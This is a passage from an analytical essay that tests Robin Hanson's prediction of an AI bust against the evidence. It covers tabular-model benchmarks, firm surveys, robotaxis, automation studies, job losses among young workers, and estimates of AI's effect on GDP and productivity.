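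That changed in 2025, when Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller, Lennart Purucker and colleagues introduced a version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. TabPFN is a neural network that they had trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, and it fills in the unknown values in a new table without further training. It beat the older methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning.

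TabPFN's inventors ran that comparison, so a broader one is useful. Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker, Andrej Tschalzev and colleagues built *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets that they keep up to date. They found that trees remained strong contenders, that neural networks had caught up when given more computing time and combined with one another, and that pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on the smaller datasets. (Purucker worked on both projects, so the two aren't fully independent.)

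This is nearly the opposite of what the pipe argument implies. Deep learning now has its clearest advantage over older methods on small tables, because someone else has already trained the model. But none of these tests measures financial returns. Benchmarks supply a clean table and a well-defined question, and Hanson's tweet was mostly about firms that have neither.

### Use and profit

The best support for Hanson's prediction comes from surveys of companies. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, reported by Stanford HAI, 88% of respondents said their organization used AI in at least one part of the business. But among those whose organizations used AI regularly, only 36% said it had improved profitability, and another 36% said it had made no difference.

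The Census Bureau's surveys of US businesses found much lower use, probably mainly because the bureau counts every small firm, while McKinsey hears mostly from larger organizations. In the Census surveys, the information sector reported the most use. Large companies were also the most likely to tell McKinsey that they had moved beyond trials, which roughly fits Hanson's large-pipe analogy.

Hanson's stronger claim, that firms following the fashion would lose money on average on their many small projects, has less support. In the 2025 survey, no more than 7% of respondents said that AI had made their costs worse. Respondents often approved the projects themselves, which weakens this evidence, since Hanson's argument about fashion was that such people have reasons to report success. Still, no survey here shows the widespread losses he described. Many companies use AI but see no improvement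 in their profits. This fits his picture of wasted effort, but it also fits an early stage of adoption, when firms pay for tools before they reorganize around them. If the share reporting better profits is still about 36% in a few years, wasted effort will look like a much better explanation.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars, which Hanson considered a likely exception, had a small bust. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in late 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. In 2019 McCluskey had thought self-driving cars were close to taking off. A reader replied that people had been telling him so for about five years, and his skepticism was justified for a while.

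Private investors still put $7.9 billion into autonomous vehicles in 2025, about 2% of private AI funding, according to Stanford HAI. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was giving more than 400,000 robotaxi rides a week by early 2026. If a full-time driver completes 80 trips a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers. Even ten times as many rides would replace only about 2% of the 2 to 3 million drivers in the White House's 2016 estimate. So after a decade, the exception Hanson made for driving has barely begun to happen, though he allowed a few decades for it.

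## What happened to jobs, pay and growth

In 2016 Hanson also thought that machines would not take half of all jobs within two decades, and that deep learning's total effect on the economy would be limited. Statistics on jobs, pay and growth are a better test of these claims than AI companies' revenue, and Hanson checked some of those statistics in 2019.

### Hanson's own test

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for early signs of an automation revolution in O*NET, a US government database that rates the features of occupations. They collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019, together with ratings of 251 other job features.

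Hanson argued in *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends. If an automation revolution had begun, he reasoned, the average level of automation should have risen faster than before, machines should have started taking over different kinds of jobs, or pay and employment should have changed where automation increased.

Pay, employment and two published measures of how vulnerable jobs are to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The 25 most useful O*NET features accounted for about 55%, and adding the other measures barely increased that share. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how much a worker repeats the same tasks. These features describe work in a bottling plant much better than anything deep learning does. They predicted automation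 as well at the end of the period as at the beginning.

More automation didn't predict changes in pay or employment either. Of the six effects that Scholl and Hanson estimated, only one was statistically significant, and it suggested that employment rises with automation. That could easily be luck, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

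They also found no significant change in the average level of automation, but this is their weakest result. An expert may judge a job against what is normal at the time, so a job that seemed highly automated in 1999 might seem only moderately automated in 2019. Hanson acknowledged that if standards drifted this way, automation may have increased greatly. There is slight evidence that they did. The experts reported no increase in automation, even though other features of jobs changed in ways that should have raised it by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical job from the 50th to roughly the 63rd percentile.

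The data are also thin, with 1,505 reports on 832 jobs over 20 years, or fewer than two per job on average. Each measured change is the difference between two imprecise judgments, which makes a real link with pay or employment hard to detect. Scholl and Hanson went further than this evidence allows when they concluded that workers have "little to fear" if a revolution does come. Two decades of gradual, mostly mechanical automation are poor evidence about a rapid change of a different kind.

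The study's data ended three years before ChatGPT's release. In May 2025 Hanson added a line to the Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data didn't change the results much. Neither gave figures there, and language models were in wide use for at most the last two of those years.

### Young workers

The best evidence that language models have affected employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do.

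Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of this gap exists because employment grew in the other occupations, and the rest because it fell in the exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

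Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay showed little sign of adjusting, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Interest rates or remote work alone can't easily explain the age pattern, so AI probably accounts for part of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

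France shows a similar pattern in hiring. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, which can offset a fall in hiring, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

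Statistics Canada, by contrast, examined labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi suspects that firms hired too many people then.

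These findings conflict less than they seem to. Statistics Canada's age band includes teenagers in shops and restaurants, whose prospects depend on many things besides AI, while the American study covers only people just out of college. The American gap is also relative, so it widens when less exposed occupations do well, and in Canada those occupations did badly. Hiring rates can stay the same while finding work gets harder, because more people may be competing for the same number of openings. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had a harder time finding work in highly exposed occupations, although workers there lost or left their jobs about as often as others.

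Scholl and Hanson's method would probably miss an effect like the American one, because they compared whole occupations and didn't separate workers by age.

The effect is also very small next to the 47% of jobs in Frey and Osborne's estimate. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of US jobs, and two fifths of those jobs are in the exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall would then be about 0.6% of all jobs, even if AI caused all of it. The shortfall matters a great deal to the people who can't get a first job, but it would have to grow almost eightyfold in the next ten years to reach 47% of all jobs.

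### Growth and productivity

So far the AI boom has affected the US economy mainly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the construction of data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output. Furman estimates that data centers alone raised GDP by about 0.3%. When the estimate includes the accompanying stock market gains, which encourage people to spend, the total effect is a 0.6% increase in GDP and a reduction of about 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate.

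In the same model, losing both the construction and the share gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. So even a bust in the everyday sense might do only modest damage to the wider economy, although Furman stresses that this is just one model.

His estimate leaves out any gain from people working more productively with AI, which is closer to what Hanson and the enthusiasts were arguing about. Furman thinks the signs of such a gain are "debatable and not large". He said in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, July 2026) that US labor productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total. That would be roughly one thirtieth of the total rise in productivity over that period, which was about 14%. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more skeptical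 and saw no AI miracle in the figures.

Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on employment and productivity were small so far, and that most of the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI spread. They also thought that large, lasting productivity gains were likely and that most of the transition was still to come.

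National growth figures are a poor measure of a single technology's effect, however. Income per person in the US has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Each of these may have kept growth from slowing without raising it above trend. A reader similarly suggested to Hanson in 2025 that AI might keep the economy on trend when it would otherwise be shrinking.

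A new industry can also grow fast before anyone notices it in GDP. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper by economists who put the growth of the US "AI economy" at 2,000% a year. An industry that started at 0.01% of GDP and kept up that rate would reach 0.2% after one year and 4.4% after two. It would be surprising if such growth lasted, but the example shows that an industry might become a large share of GDP within two years of being too small to notice.

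### Hanson's defense: slow technologies

Hanson responded to the language model boom in a 2025 Overcoming Bias post, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*. "GPT" here means general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, not OpenAI's models. He argued that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganize their work and invest in other things that made the technology useful. He expected the same of AI. Millions of people were already paying about $10 a month for language models, but he was looking for effects large enough to change economic growth or the share of people in the workforce.

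MIT researcher Andrew McAfee had argued that generative AI would spread faster than earlier technologies because it reaches people over the internet and understands ordinary language. Hanson replied that adding economic value takes much more than that. A reader said AI was improving at least five times as fast as internet technology had in the 1990s. Hanson answered that personal experience of the tools was the wrong measure and that changes in large parts of the economy would be more relevant.

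This argument differs from the pipe analogy of 2016. Hanson now described AI as general, not specialized, and expected its effect to be big but late. The newer argument fits language models much better, but in making it he dropped much of the older one. He also wrote that the current boom in shares and enthusiasm would end "soon", the word he had used nine years earlier.

### Why the last tasks matter most

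Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists, explain slow growth more formally by treating production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

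A simplified example shows how tasks that still need people limit output. Suppose a unit of output takes one hour of human work, divided among many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do a share *s* of the work at no cost, each unit needs only 1 − *s* hours of human work. When displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the same workforce can produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much.

| Share of work that machines do | Output, as a multiple of the old level | Extra growth per year if spread over 20 years |
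|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| 47% | 1.9 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% |

Automating almost half of all work at no cost would less than double output, but going from 90% to 99% automation would multiply it by ten. The work that still needs people therefore holds back growth until machines can do nearly everything, and then output rises quickly. This arithmetic leaves out limits on energy, land and materials, which would slow growth near the end. It also assumes that people can't switch from goods that still need human labor to goods that machines make cheaply. If they can, growth would pick up sooner.

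### Can AI do the reorganizing?

Reorganizing a firm is itself one of these tasks, and if only people can do it, it may hold back everything else. The most serious objection to Hanson's defense is therefore a reader's comment on his 2025 Overcoming Bias post. The reader argued that AI could do much of the adaptation and reorganization itself, so it should spread faster than electricity or computers did. Hanson replied that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task of reorg work anytime soon".

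That reply was too strong by late 2026, at least for the technical part of the work. Carollo and colleagues cite models that complete longer and longer software projects, AI tools that speed up AI research, and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Furman used an AI coding tool to work with the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model. An agent that can do such things can also clean a company's data, connect its old systems and rewrite its software around a new process. In 2016 Hanson listed messy data and a shortage of skills among the obstacles inside firms, and agents can now help with both.

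But he had also listed departments that don't want to give up control of their data. An agent needs nobody's permission to solve a mathematical problem. It can also draft a plan to merge two departments, but managers still have to agree to the plan, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade the staff to work differently.

Firms' own reports suggest that this part remains slow. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais 2026). Genre and Parpais concluded that the main challenge had shifted from adopting AI to using it to improve how firms work. Storm's *Russell's Teapot*, a paper very critical of the AI industry, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which around 80% reported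 that AI had no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

Furman divides companies into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI before it produces anything. Most have not really used it at scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. He expects the others to follow, and his best guess is that US productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year. That would be a large effect compared with past technologies, and hard to call "limited", but it is far below the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.
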